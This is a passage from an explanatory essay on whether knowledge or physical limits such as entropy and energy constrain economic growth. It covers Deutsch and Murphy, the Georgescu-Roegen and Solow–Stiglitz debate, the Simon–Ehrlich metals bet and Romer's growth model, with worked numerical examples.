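# Is knowledge or nature the limit on economic growth? David Deutsch's claim and the objections from physics

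## The question and the terms it turns on

Economic growth is the rise in an economy's real output, the value of the goods and services it produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Lenders, pension planners and governments assume that growth will continue. Economists, ecologists and physicists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether it can continue indefinitely. Optimists argue that knowledge can sustain it, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same land, metal and energy, and nobody has shown that such ideas must run out. Sceptics reply that the planet has a fixed size and can shed only so much heat without warming up.

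The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, is one of the boldest optimists. In a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, Deutsch (2005) argued that even the near-vacuum between galaxies contains enough matter and energy for a colony of scientists, if they knew how to use it. He extended the claim to Earth: "The limiting factor, there and here, is not resources but knowledge." By knowledge he means roughly any information that makes it possible to bring about a physical change, which includes more than science.

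Other physicists argue from arithmetic that no physical quantity can grow exponentially for long. In *Limits to economic growth*, Thomas Murphy (2022) argued that a finite world cannot support indefinite growth in resource extraction, and that energy use could keep growing at its recent rate for a few centuries at most.

The two claims are about different things, and neither is directly about output. *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, recounts an argument between Murphy and an economics professor. They quickly agreed that energy use on Earth must reach an upper bound within centuries, but disagreed about whether the economy could keep growing afterwards. In *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a post on his own blog, Do the Math, Murphy conceded that the end of economic growth is "not as direct a result of physics" as the end of physical growth. Whether economic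 growth must end therefore depends a good deal on what counts as output.

### What output measures

Output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is a sum of quantities, each multiplied by its price. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, explain it with an imaginary country called Simplexia, which produces only housing and entertainment and makes both from a fixed area of land. If $z_1$ square metres of land go to housing and $z_2$ to entertainment, output is

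$$Y = p_1 a_1 z_1 + p_2 a_2 z_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amounts of housing and entertainment that one square metre of land yields.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Simplexia has 1,000 square metres of land and uses half for housing and half for entertainment. Each square metre of land provides either one square metre of housing, worth 10 dollars a year, or two hours of entertainment a year, worth 6 dollars an hour. Housing then contributes 5,000 dollars a year and entertainment 6,000, for a total output of 11,000 dollars.

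Simplexia's output can rise without any new land. If builders learn to add a second storey, $a_1$ doubles and output rises to 16,000 dollars. Television would similarly raise $a_2$, since a play on one stage could then entertain far more people. Output can also rise if people change what they buy. If 100 square metres move from housing to entertainment, Simplexia loses 1,000 dollars' worth of housing and gains 1,200 dollars' worth of entertainment, so output rises by 200 dollars. According to Abbot and Malani, such a shift raises output only if $p_1/p_2$ is smaller than $a_2/a_1$. Here the ratios are 1.67 and 2.

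The second route reaches its limit sooner than the first. At these prices and yields, output cannot exceed 12,000 dollars, even if the country produces only theatre and no housing. Long before that, housing would become scarcer and its price would rise. Once the price reached 12 dollars, shifting further would bring no gain. Growth that continues indefinitely has to come from the $a$ terms, or from new goods that people value more than the old ones.

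Economists calculate "real" output using the prices of a chosen year, so that inflation alone does not count as growth. GDP omits much that people value. For example, it includes a babysitter's work but not a parent's. Growth can refer to total output or to output per person, which grow at different rates when the population changes.

### Which input holds output back

Deutsch's phrase "limiting factor" is close in meaning to the economic term "binding constraint". An input is a binding constraint when a little more of it would raise output and more of the other inputs would add little or nothing.

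An imaginary village bakery receives 100 kilograms of flour a day. Each loaf uses half a kilogram and sells for 4 dollars, and the villagers will buy at most 80 loaves of any one kind a day. With only one recipe, the bakery sells 80 loaves, earns 320 dollars and has 60 kilograms of flour left over. More flour would not increase its revenue, but a recipe for a second kind of bread would double it.

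| Recipes known | Flour used | Daily takings | Gain from 10 kg more flour | Gain from one more recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 kg | 320 dollars | none | 320 dollars |
| 2 | 80 kg | 640 dollars | none | 160 dollars |
| 3 | 100 kg | 800 dollars | 80 dollars | none |

By the third recipe, the bakery has more ideas than it has flour to try, so flour is now the constraint. The flour supply hasn't changed, but the bakery has reached the limit of that supply by getting better at everything else. So if knowledge was the constraint in the past, that is weak evidence that it always will be.

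The last cell of the table assumes that a fourth recipe makes another half-kilogram loaf. If it instead makes an equally good loaf from 400 grams of flour, eighty of those loaves take 32 kilograms, the other 68 kilograms make 136 ordinary loaves, and the bakery sells 216 loaves instead of 200. So knowledge can still raise output when a material is the limit. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far this can go. Bread must contain some flour, which limits how much a baker can save on each loaf, but a baker who invents something people prefer to bread has more room to improve.

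Another difference between flour and recipes is that baking a loaf uses up the flour but not the recipe. The baker can use the recipe again, and a second bakery can use it at the same time. Economists call goods like the recipe non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once without depleting them.

If every shortage counts as a shortage of knowledge, the claim that knowledge is the limiting factor can never turn out false. In Deutsch's broad sense of "knowledge", one could say that the bakery short of flour lacks the knowledge of how to grow more wheat, and that may be true. In the small-increase test, we avoid this problem by holding the flour fixed and asking what another recipe would add.

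### Energy, and what people use up

The textbook *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet* (Murphy, 2022) defines energy as the capacity to do work, which means applying a force through a distance, as in lifting a box onto a shelf. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts, or joules per second. Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts.

Energy changes form, but the total stays the same. An apple that drops from a tree loses height and gains speed, and when it lands the same energy remains as a very slight warming of the apple and the ground. People can still run short of usable energy, because real processes turn energy into forms less suited to driving other processes (Szargut 2005). An account of energy therefore needs a measure of quality as well as quantity. In 1956 the engineer Zoran Rant proposed the name exergy for this measure. Exergy is what people use up when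 they "use energy", and Science Europe, an association of research organisations, defines it as "the energy available for work".

Exergy only runs down because of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. More exactly, entropy reflects the number of ways the microscopic parts of a system could be arranged without changing its total energy. Murphy illustrates this with a box that holds four white and four red molecules, four on each side. Only one arrangement puts all the white ones on the left, while 36 put two of each colour on both sides, so molecules left to chance will usually be mixed. A real gas has so many molecules that, for practical purposes, they will always be mixed. This is the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system (one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings) never falls.

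This lets us calculate how much work a given amount of heat can do. When heat enters or leaves a large body, the body's entropy changes by the amount of heat divided by the body's temperature in kelvin, the scale that starts at absolute zero. For example, suppose a furnace at 800 kelvin supplies 1,000 joules of heat in surroundings at 300 kelvin (a warm day).

1. The furnace loses 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25 units of entropy.
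2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least 1.25 units.
3. To gain that much at 300 kelvin, they must receive at least 1.25 × 300 = 375 joules of heat.
4. At most 625 joules remain to do work.

The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is $1 - T_c/T_h$, where $T_h$ is the temperature of the hot source and $T_c$ that of the cold surroundings. Real power stations convert 30 to 40 percent. The exergy of the 1,000 joules was 625 joules. The 375 joules that went into the surroundings still exist, but they have no exergy.

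Most of the 625 joules of work also ends up as waste heat. A moving car warms its engine, brakes and tyres, and it stirs the air, which friction then slows and warms. A refrigerator releases more heat into the kitchen than it removes from the food. Nearly all the energy people use on Earth becomes waste heat, whatever its source, with small exceptions such as radio signals that escape into space. That heat leaves the planet as infrared radiation.

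The second law forbids a fall in entropy only in an isolated system, and Earth is open to sunlight, so the law does not imply that the economy must run down. The planet radiates away about as much energy as it absorbs, but sunlight comes from a surface at roughly 5,800 kelvin and Earth's radiation from a far cooler one. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) estimates that Earth emits about twenty infrared photons for every solar photon it receives, and so exports about twenty times as much entropy as it takes in. That difference supplies exergy every day, and nearly all life depends on it. The supply is large, but people do not control the rate at which it arrives.

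Matter is different because Earth keeps nearly all of its atoms, gaining a few from meteorites and losing a few through escaping gas and spacecraft. The copper in a discarded phone still exists, just as waste heat does, but it is scattered among other rubbish, and gathering it again takes exergy.

### The arithmetic of compound growth

A quantity that grows at a steady rate $r$ multiplies by $e^{rt}$ over $t$ years. For a tenfold increase, $rt$ must equal the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. An economy growing at 2.3 percent a year therefore becomes 10 times larger in one century, 100 times larger in two and 10,000 times larger in four. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, or 30 years here.

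Murphy chose 2.3 percent a year partly because it makes the arithmetic easy, but it is close to the historical growth rate of world energy use. Abbot and Malani put that rate at 2.07 percent a year between 1965 and 2020, which would multiply energy use by a little under eight in a century.

People tend to misjudge such growth, as Murphy's textbook illustrates with bacteria that double every ten minutes and fill a jar at midnight. At 11 o'clock the jar is less than 2 percent full, and at 11:50 it is half full. Suppose that at 11:30 an explorer finds three more jars of the same size. The colony now has four times the space, but it fills all four jars by 12:20.

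If a quantity grows exponentially, the size of the resource has a fairly small effect on when growth reaches its limit. At 2.3 percent a year, underestimating the limit tenfold puts the date wrong by only a century. The growth rate matters more, since halving it doubles the time left. But growth need not be exponential. In the Do the Math post's example, an economy that starts growing at 5 percent and then adds the same absolute amount every year doubles in 20 years, by which time its growth rate has fallen to 2.5 percent. It could keep getting richer for a very long time while its growth rate fell towards zero.

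### Three questions that people run together

Deutsch and Murphy could both be right, because "is there a limit to growth?" can mean at least three things.

The question can mean whether a limit exists at all. For energy use on Earth, the answer is yes, and Abbot and Malani, who are much more hopeful than Murphy about growth, explicitly say that limits exist. Deutsch's claim excludes anything the laws of physics forbid. Whether output has a limit is still an open question, because output is a sum of quantities weighted by prices, and such a sum has no physical ceiling of its own. Even Murphy does not think a ceiling on output would end innovation.

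It can also mean when a limit would start to bind. That depends on growth rates decades or centuries ahead, which nobody knows. A real limit may also not matter, because something else restricts growth first. The economist J. Barkley Rosser (2021), in *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics*, accepts that entropy limits growth, but notes the objection that this limit lies many orders of magnitude above more immediate ones, such as the damage to the climate from burning fossil fuels.

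"Limit" can also mean what constrains output now, as in the bakery example. The question is then whether a little more research, or a little more energy or copper, would raise output next year. Calculations about boiling oceans don't answer that question, and a copper shortage this year doesn't show that growth must end. The answer can also vary from place to place. A factory that loses power every afternoon may gain more from a reliable supply than from a new design, while a laboratory with plenty of electricity may lack only a good idea.

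## 1971 to 1997: entropy, substitution and the bet on metal prices

Economists had worried about coal and farmland since the nineteenth century, but the present dispute over physics and growth dates from the early 1970s. In 1971 Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist at Vanderbilt University, published *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process*. *The Limits to Growth*, a computer study of the world economy, came out a few months later. In 1974 Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, American economists who both later won Nobel prizes, replied with models in which an economy can run forever on a finite stock of a resource.

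### Production as the making of waste

Georgescu-Roegen had made his name in mathematical economics before he decided that economists were describing production wrongly. As Couix (2019) recounts in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, he began from the laws of thermodynamics. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People cannot create matter or energy. A factory only rearranges what it takes in.
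2. Rearranging things uses up exergy, which Georgescu-Roegen called "available energy". Someone who burns a lump of coal gets heat, ash and gases, and nobody can burn that lump again.
3. An economy therefore takes in low-entropy things, such as coal and rich ore, and sooner or later turns all of them into high-entropy waste. The useful goods in between wear out too.
4. The low entropy in Earth's crust is a stock that nobody can refill. The more people take from it each year, the sooner it runs out.

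If the stock is $S$ and people use an average of $r$ a year, it lasts at most $S/r$ years. Georgescu-Roegen concluded from this that each new Cadillac uses up low entropy that could have gone into a plough for someone in the future.

The sum leaves out solar energy. In *Terrestrial and Solar Resources in a Steady State Economy*, Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, explains that solar energy and underground resources are scarce in different ways. The sun's stock of energy is practically infinite, but it reaches Earth at a rate people can't change. Ores and fossil fuels are limited in total, but people can dig them up as fast as they like. Growth that depends on them must eventually end, while an economy that ran on sunlight would be limited in size but not in how long it could last. The economist Lozada (2017) concluded that the long-run entropy constraint is "probably not binding".

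Georgescu-Roegen held that a thing must have low entropy to have economic value, but that low entropy is not enough. His example was the poisonous mushroom, which has low entropy but no economic value. This is sensible, but it leaves the argument that entropy limits growth incomplete, because a limit on joules of exergy does not by itself limit output if a joule has no fixed value.

### Can matter be recycled completely?

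Georgescu-Roegen also came to believe that matter degrades much as energy does. Tyres and coins, for example, wear down into particles that nobody recovers. He proposed a "fourth law" of thermodynamics, under which a system that exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings can never recycle all its matter. Earth is almost such a system. The proposal put him at odds with Daly, who wanted a steady-state economy with a constant population and a constant stock of goods, because even that economy would run down if matter inevitably scatters.

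Physicists do not accept this as a law, because people with an outside source of usable energy can gather scattered copper again. Robert Ayres, a physicist turned economist, argued in 1999 that sunlight could in principle power recycling indefinitely.

The minimum work needed to gather dispersed atoms is surprisingly small. To collect $N$ atoms from a very dilute mixture at temperature $T$ takes at least

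$$W = N k T \ln(1/x)$$

where $x$ is the fraction of particles that are the wanted kind and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a kilogram of copper dissolved in water at one part per billion by weight, the minimum is about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. Because of the logarithm, making the copper ten times more dilute adds only about a tenth to that figure.

Recovering the copper in practice would take far more energy than the theoretical minimum. That kilogram is spread through a million tonnes of water, and lifting that much water by one metre takes about 2,700 kilowatt-hours, more than 10,000 times the minimum. Complete recycling is therefore possible in principle but can take an enormous amount of energy in practice. How close people get to it depends on how much exergy they have and how clever their methods are.

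### The Limits to Growth

Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, officials and scientists. Their model linked world population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. More industry meant more food but also more pollution, and as the best ores ran out, mining took a growing share of the world's capital. When the modellers let past trends continue, resources ran short and both industry and population collapsed before 2100. When they doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

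The model contained no prices, so it could not represent a manufacturer switching from copper to aluminium because copper had become expensive. Technology improved only in runs where the modellers wrote in an improvement. Both omissions are important because rising prices and new techniques are the reasons economists usually give for expecting shortages to ease.

Most economists disliked both *The Limits to Growth* and Georgescu-Roegen's book, as Levallois (2010) documents in *Can De-Growth Be Considered a Policy Option*. Georgescu-Roegen offered to help answer the critics. Solow told an audience in 1973 that he had, "like everyone else, been suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth*, and then decided to find out what economic theory could say about exhaustible resources.

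### How an economy could live on a shrinking resource

In the abstract of his 1974 paper, Stiglitz noted that nineteenth-century prophets of doom had been wrong, and asked whether they had merely got the date wrong or had left something out. He listed three forces that work against scarcity: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital, and returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs can more than double output. The famous version of the model uses only the first two.

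Solow wrote output as

$$Q = K^{\alpha} R^{\beta} L^{\gamma}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

where $K$ is the stock of capital (machines and buildings), $R$ is the amount of the resource used in a year and $L$ is labour. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 percent. In a competitive market it is also the share of national income that goes to the input's owners. Without any of the resource, output is zero.

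Solow then asked whether a constant population with no technical progress could consume the same amount every year forever. He proved that it can if and only if capital's share exceeds the resource's share ($\alpha > \beta$).

One can see why without the full proof. With output and labour fixed, the equation makes $R$ proportional to $K^{-\alpha/\beta}$, so resource use can fall as capital accumulates. If firms add the same amount of capital every year, capital grows linearly and resource use eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^{\alpha/\beta}$. Total resource use over all future years is then finite only if $\alpha/\beta$ is greater than 1.

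In an invented economy, capital's share is 20 percent and the resource's share is 10 percent. The economy has 5,000 tonnes of the resource, enough for 50 years at the current rate of 100 tonnes a year. Each year firms add capital equal to 2 percent of the original stock, and none of it wears out. Output stays the same throughout.

| Year | Capital | Resource used that year | Output per tonne | Resource left |
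|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 tonnes | 1 | 5,000 tonnes |
| 50 | 2 | 25 tonnes | 4 | 2,500 tonnes |
| 450 | 10 | 1 tonne | 100 | 500 tonnes |
| 4,950 | 100 | 10 kilograms | 10,000 | 50 tonnes |

(Capital and output per tonne are multiples of their starting values.)

The 50-year supply never runs out. If the two shares were equal, resource use would fall only in proportion to the growth of capital, and the same 5,000 tonnes would run out after 86 years.

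Stiglitz added technical progress at a steady rate $\lambda$ and a population growing at a rate $n$:

$$Q = e^{\lambda t} K^{\alpha} R^{\beta} L^{\gamma}$$

He found that consumption per person can stay constant if and only if $n < \lambda/\beta$. Dividing by the resource's share, $\beta$, makes this condition easier to meet. If the share is 10 percent, progress that raises output by 0.2 percent a year has the same effect as making each tonne go 2 percent further every year. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, output must also grow by 1 percent, and resource use can shrink by 1 percent a year. An economy that starts by using 50 tonnes a year and cuts its use at that rate will never use more than 5,000 tonnes in total. With a constant population, any positive rate of progress is enough.

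### What the model takes for granted

Both results require output per tonne to rise without limit. In the Stiglitz example, after a thousand years it would be about 485 million times higher and the population would be 22,000 times larger.

Solow was open about this assumption. If output per tonne had an upper limit, he pointed out, a finite stock could yield only a finite total, and the only consumption anyone could maintain forever would be zero. He wrote that the interesting case is one where "the average product of R has no upper bound", so he chose the assumption because it made the question worth asking. The theorem shows what follows if resource productivity can rise forever, but it gives no evidence that productivity can do so.

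Georgescu-Roegen called the model a "conjuring trick". In *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (ed. V. Kerry Smith, 1979), he objected that machines are made from resources, so piling up capital would exhaust the stock faster. Couix answers that Solow's equations already cover this, since capital comes out of output and making output uses the resource. That defence is mathematically correct, but it works only because the amount of the resource needed to make a machine falls towards zero, along with the amount needed for everything else.

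Ayres and Miller (1980), in *The Role of Technological Change*, built a growth model in which people can invest in knowledge as well as machines. Knowledge substitutes for scarce resources by making their use more efficient. But technical efficiency has an upper limit in the model, because every machine must contain some of the resource and replacing worn-out machines requires a continuing supply.

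The invented economy in the table shows how much depends on this. If its original machines contain 500 tonnes of the resource and new ones need just as much for their size, firms put another 10 tonnes a year into machinery, and the stock that would otherwise last forever runs out in year 135. Wear and tear causes a similar problem. If the original capital is worth three years' output and 5 percent of it wears out annually, replacing it takes 15 percent of output at the start. By the time capital has grown tenfold, replacement would take 150 percent of output, which is impossible. Fast enough technical progress could sustain the economy, but accumulating capital alone could not.

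It is partly an empirical question whether real economies can substitute as freely as the model's. Economists measure the ease of substitution by an elasticity, which is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. If it stays below 1, there is a maximum output per tonne. Solow and Stiglitz cited estimates above 1 by the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin. In Smith's collection, Stiglitz added that land's share of national income had once been as much as half and was now far smaller, although there were many more people per acre. If land had been hard to replace, its share should have risen.

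Stiglitz admitted that such evidence might mislead, because substitution could be easy while a resource is plentiful and become hard as it gets scarce. He doubted that past data could settle the matter. Georgescu-Roegen agreed, and compared relying on such data to watching one person until the age of 30 and concluding that he will never develop hardened arteries. The data came from a century of unusually rich mineral discoveries, so they fitted a theory of continuous growth.

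Stiglitz nevertheless thought that the pessimists had to show that people can't switch to goods that need less of the resource, that tastes won't adapt, and that technical progress is unlikely to help. Georgescu-Roegen replied that the optimists had offered no acceptable proof that substitution was easy. His objection seems right, because a forecast that substitution will continue for thousands of years needs as much support as a forecast that it will stop.

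Georgescu-Roegen's proof of a limit was weak. In 1975 he suggested that the maximum efficiency of heat engines, $1 - T_c/T_h$, caps technical progress in general. Couix points out that he applied it first to the extraction of fuel, where it doesn't fit because an oil company spends energy on drilling but does not turn that energy into oil. Even for a real engine, the formula limits the work obtained from a given amount of heat, not how much people will value what the engine does.

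### The exchange of 1997

Georgescu-Roegen died in 1994 without getting a proper answer. Three years later the journal *Ecological Economics* devoted an issue to him, guest-edited by Daly. Costanza (1997), in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*, explained that the journal invited Solow and Stiglitz to respond because Daly's paper was close to a direct challenge to them.

Daly compared production to following a recipe. The oldest growth models included only capital and labour, so he likened them to a cook baking a cake without ingredients. Solow and Stiglitz added natural resources, the equivalent of some flour and eggs, but their cook could still make the cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients by stirring faster and using a larger oven.

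The point of the joke is that capital and resources do different jobs. Daly (2007), in *Ecological Economics and Sustainable Development*, distinguishes agents, such as cooks and ovens, from the material they transform. Agents can often replace one another, as a mixer replaces a cook's arm, and so can materials. But an agent can replace material only by reducing waste. A press that makes boards from sawdust saves timber, but once all the sawdust is being used, a better press can't save any more.

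In *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz* (1997), Stiglitz replied that Daly had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which was to show whether growth could continue over the next 50 to 60 years. Economists write such models as if they ran to infinity, he wrote, "but no one takes these limits seriously". Several contributors thought he had invented this defence for the occasion, but he had made a similar one in 1979, when he set aside long-run problems "arising from the laws of thermodynamics".

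The shorter horizon protects Stiglitz from much of the criticism, but it also makes the 1974 results much less interesting. Solow's condition hardly matters over 60 years, because even the economy with equal shares could keep its output constant for 86 years. A model that covers only the next two generations cannot support the claim that growth has no physical limit, and Stiglitz did not say it could.

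His better reply was that economists measure output by the value of the services that goods provide, not by weight. A drinks can used far less aluminium in 1997 than it had a few years earlier, and a pocket calculator weighing a few ounces could do a job for which a statistician had needed "pounds and pounds of heavy calculating machines" half a century before. He added that nobody was disputing the laws of thermodynamics.

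Daly had anticipated this point in the paper that Stiglitz was answering. He argued that a service is still physical, since it consists in the use of a person or thing for a period of time. An hour with a doctor is an hour whether or not the patient gets better. That is true, but it doesn't show that the value of services must stop growing. A doctor can learn to cure more diseases in the same hour and the same consulting room, and people will pay more for that hour. Ayres sympathised with much of Daly's case but denied that there is any finite limit to the services people can get from a given amount of material if it is reused, repaired and recycled.

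Daly also overstated his argument. He claimed that if resources are held fixed, extra labour or capital can't increase output, because there is no extra material to make it from. This is true of output measured in kilograms, once there is no waste left to cut, but not of output measured in money. A baker who spends longer decorating a cake can sell it for more without using more flour.

Solow's reply mostly restated his position, but he also gave short answers to five questions that Daly wanted students to put to their professors. He agreed that economic activity must satisfy mass balance, the rule that the matter going into a process equals the matter coming out. Asked why standard production functions ignore this rule, he said that it had not so far been "a controlling factor in the growth of industrial economies". He agreed that the economy depends entirely on the environment for its materials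 and for somewhere to put its waste. He also accepted the entropy law, but thought it had "no immediate practical importance" for modelling a brief moment in a small corner of the universe.

Daly thought the last answer showed that Solow associated entropy only with the remote death of the universe. Daly was right that the entropy law also matters now, because it prevents anyone from burning a lump of coal twice or building a perfectly efficient power station. But Solow had the stronger argument on mass balance, because a physical law can always hold without being what currently limits output. The bakery with 60 kilograms of flour left over obeys mass balance, yet it needs another recipe more than it needs flour.

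Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Solow and Stiglitz used "substitution" to mean several things, including a change of fuel, a shift to goods that need fewer resources, and a way of making the same goods with fewer resources. Their equations, with one kind of capital, one resource and one kind of output, represent none of these directly. The ecological economists never worked out how kilograms and joules relate to value. In a later essay, Solow moved some way from the 1974 model. By 2009 he thought it more realistic to ask how an economy switches to a renewable source such as sunlight than how it could make an exhaustible one last forever.

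### Simon, Ehrlich and five metals

While theorists debated growth over infinite time horizons, the economist Julian Simon offered a bet on metal prices over a shorter period. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argued that all other resources depend on human ingenuity. In his account, a shortage raises prices, which gives people a reason to find new deposits or invent alternatives, and these usually leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. He argued that people want copper for services such as carrying telephone calls, which other materials can also provide.

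Simon's best-known opponent was Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had predicted mass starvation. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that the price of any raw material his opponents chose would fall. Ehrlich and two other scientists, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted the bet and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

The journalist John Tierney described the contract in *Betting the Planet* (1990). On paper, Ehrlich's group bought 200 dollars' worth of each metal at September 1980 prices, for a total of 1,000 dollars. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the metals were worth more than 1,000 dollars, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich's group would pay it to him. Simon could win at most 1,000 dollars but could lose any amount.

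World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket lost about 58 percent of its real value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Tierney attributed the fall largely to the kind of ingenuity Simon had counted on: miners found new deposits, ceramics replaced tungsten in cutting tools, and telephone companies switched from copper wire to satellites and optical fibre. An international tin cartel also broke up.

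The timing of the bet favored Simon. In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) used the real prices of the same metals from 1900 to 2008 to replay the bet from every possible starting year. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent, and 59.5 percent of the 84 bets lasting 25 years. The decade of the actual bet, 1980 to 1990, was among his 15 worst, and 1998 to 2008 was his best.

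Earlier results were more favourable to Simon. David McClintick and Ross Emmett found in 2005 that he would have won by large margins in five of the ten decades of the twentieth century, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century. Mark Perry calculated in 2008 that Simon would have won a rematch covering the 1990s. These results are compatible with the less favourable ones, because Kiel and colleagues included the commodity boom after 2000 and because a few steep falls can outweigh many smaller rises.

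The 99 bets also provide less evidence than 99 independent bets would, because they overlap. A bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, so the whole record contains fewer than eleven separate decades. The record shows no steady trend in either direction. This weakens the case for citing the 1990 cheque as proof of abundance, and it weakens forecasts of imminent scarcity at least as much, because the world was using much more metal in 2008 than in 1900.

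### What a falling price can show

Replaying the bet assumes that prices measure scarcity. The economist Richard Norgaard challenged that assumption in *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity* (1990). He argued that prices show how scarce a resource is only if the people trading it already know, in which case a researcher could ask them instead. If the traders don't know, prices reflect their mistaken beliefs. For example, European settlers in New England farmed stony ground because they had never seen the Midwest. Growing grain became cheaper as they moved west, although the amount of land on the continent hadn't changed.

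Prices are still useful despite Norgaard's objection. A mining company can know what its next tonne of copper will cost to dig up without knowing how much copper the planet holds, and prices reflect such costs fairly well. They are much less informative about how much copper will be left in a century.

Georgescu-Roegen had made a related complaint in Smith's collection. He argued that the fair price of something irreplaceable is what it would fetch at an auction open to everyone who might want it. If he and a neighbour who hated Renaissance painting were the only bidders, he might get the *Mona Lisa* for a few dollars. Similarly, people not yet born can't bid for oil. The usual reply is that each owner expects to sell to a later owner, so future demand affects today's price. He answered that owners look ahead about thirty years at most, and that American oilmen would have pumped less if they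 had foreseen the shortages of the 1970s.

A resource's price can fall even as the resource becomes scarcer. Stiglitz explained in the same book that in a competitive market the price minus the cost of extraction should rise at the rate of interest, because otherwise owners would gain by selling earlier or later. Suppose a kilogram of metal sells for 10 dollars and costs 9 dollars to extract. The owner gets the remaining dollar for giving up metal that could have been sold later. At 3 percent interest, that dollar grows to 1.34 dollars over ten years. If better machinery meanwhile cuts the cost of extraction to 6 dollars, the price falls to 7.34 dollars. Anyone who bet on a lower price would win, although less metal is left and the part of the price that reflects its scarcity has risen by a third.

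Simon's win was therefore good evidence on the question he and Ehrlich had bet on. In the 1980s, improvements in supply and a shift to other materials more than kept pace with population growth, and these five metals did not become a tighter constraint on output. His win was no evidence about how much metal the crust contains, or how much exergy people will need to extract it when the richer ores are gone. Metal prices also gave no information about waste heat or carbon dioxide, since hardly anyone in the 1980s had to pay for releasing them.

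The two men never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered one on fifteen trends, among them global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air and farmland per person. Simon turned it down because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. *Truth Serum*, a blog post about these offers, quotes a later appraisal in which Ehrlich and Schneider win the farmland wager without any search for suitable data, because the population had grown so much between 1994 and 2004 that farmland per person must have shrunk. Simon could have accepted this and replied that farmers were getting more food from each hectare.

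## 1990 to 2023: ideas as the source of growth, and whether they are getting harder to find

In Stiglitz's 1974 model, an economy could keep running on a shrinking resource because technology improved at a steady rate. Stiglitz did not explain what caused the improvement. In 1990 Paul Romer, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize, built a model in which firms improve technology by paying people to do research.

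Romer (1990) began *Endogenous Technological Change* by observing that raw materials had stayed the same while the instructions for combining them had improved enormously. A century earlier, the only way to make pictures with iron oxide was to use it as a pigment. By 1990 manufacturers were coating plastic tape with it for use in video recorders.

Such instructions are non-rival, and Romer illustrated why that matters with a computer company. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte hard disk. A factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 disks a year, which is 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer printed "trillion", which is the number of bytes.) To double its output, the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design in both places. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte disk that the same factory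 could make, two factories would make 200,000 of these disks a year. Doubling the design hours, factories and workers would therefore triple the storage produced.

In symbols, if $X$ stands for all the physical inputs and $A$ for the designs, then

$$F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), \qquad F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)$$

If competition pushed the price of a disk down to the cost of making one more, the company would earn enough to pay for the factory and the workers but not the engineers who designed the disk. In Romer's model, inventors therefore hold patents. A patent stops a rival from selling the disk, but the rival's engineers can still read the patent and learn from it, so every design makes later designers more productive at no charge.

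### Endless growth from a fixed number of researchers

Romer turned this last point into an equation for new designs:

$$\dot A = \delta H_A A$$

Here $A$ is the number of existing designs, $\dot A$ is the number added each year, $H_A$ is the amount of skilled labour in research and $\delta$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate of $\delta H_A$, which stays the same as long as the number of researchers does.

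Suppose 100 researchers start with 1,000 designs and increase the total by 2 percent a year. They produce 20 designs in the first year. After 35 years there are 2,000 designs, and 100 researchers produce 40 a year. After 350 years there are about a million, and 100 researchers produce 20,000 a year. They are no cleverer than the original 100, but each is about a thousand times as productive because they can build on earlier designs.

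Growth continues forever in Romer's model only because researchers produce new knowledge in exact proportion to the existing stock, $A$. Romer acknowledged that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If knowledge helped researchers less and less as it accumulated, growth would slow. He thought only evidence could settle whether research opportunities were running out, and he saw no sign in recent history that they were.

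Solow had made the same kind of choice in 1974, when he assumed that output per tonne of a resource could rise without limit. Romer's model also leaves out land, metals and energy, so it can't rule them out as limits on growth. The model offers a possible source for the steady progress that Stiglitz needed, if the proportionality holds.

### Counting the mixtures

One reason to expect many new ideas is that old ones can be combined in so many ways. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, cites Romer's 1993 remark that a children's chemistry set has more possible combinations of ingredients than the universe has atoms.

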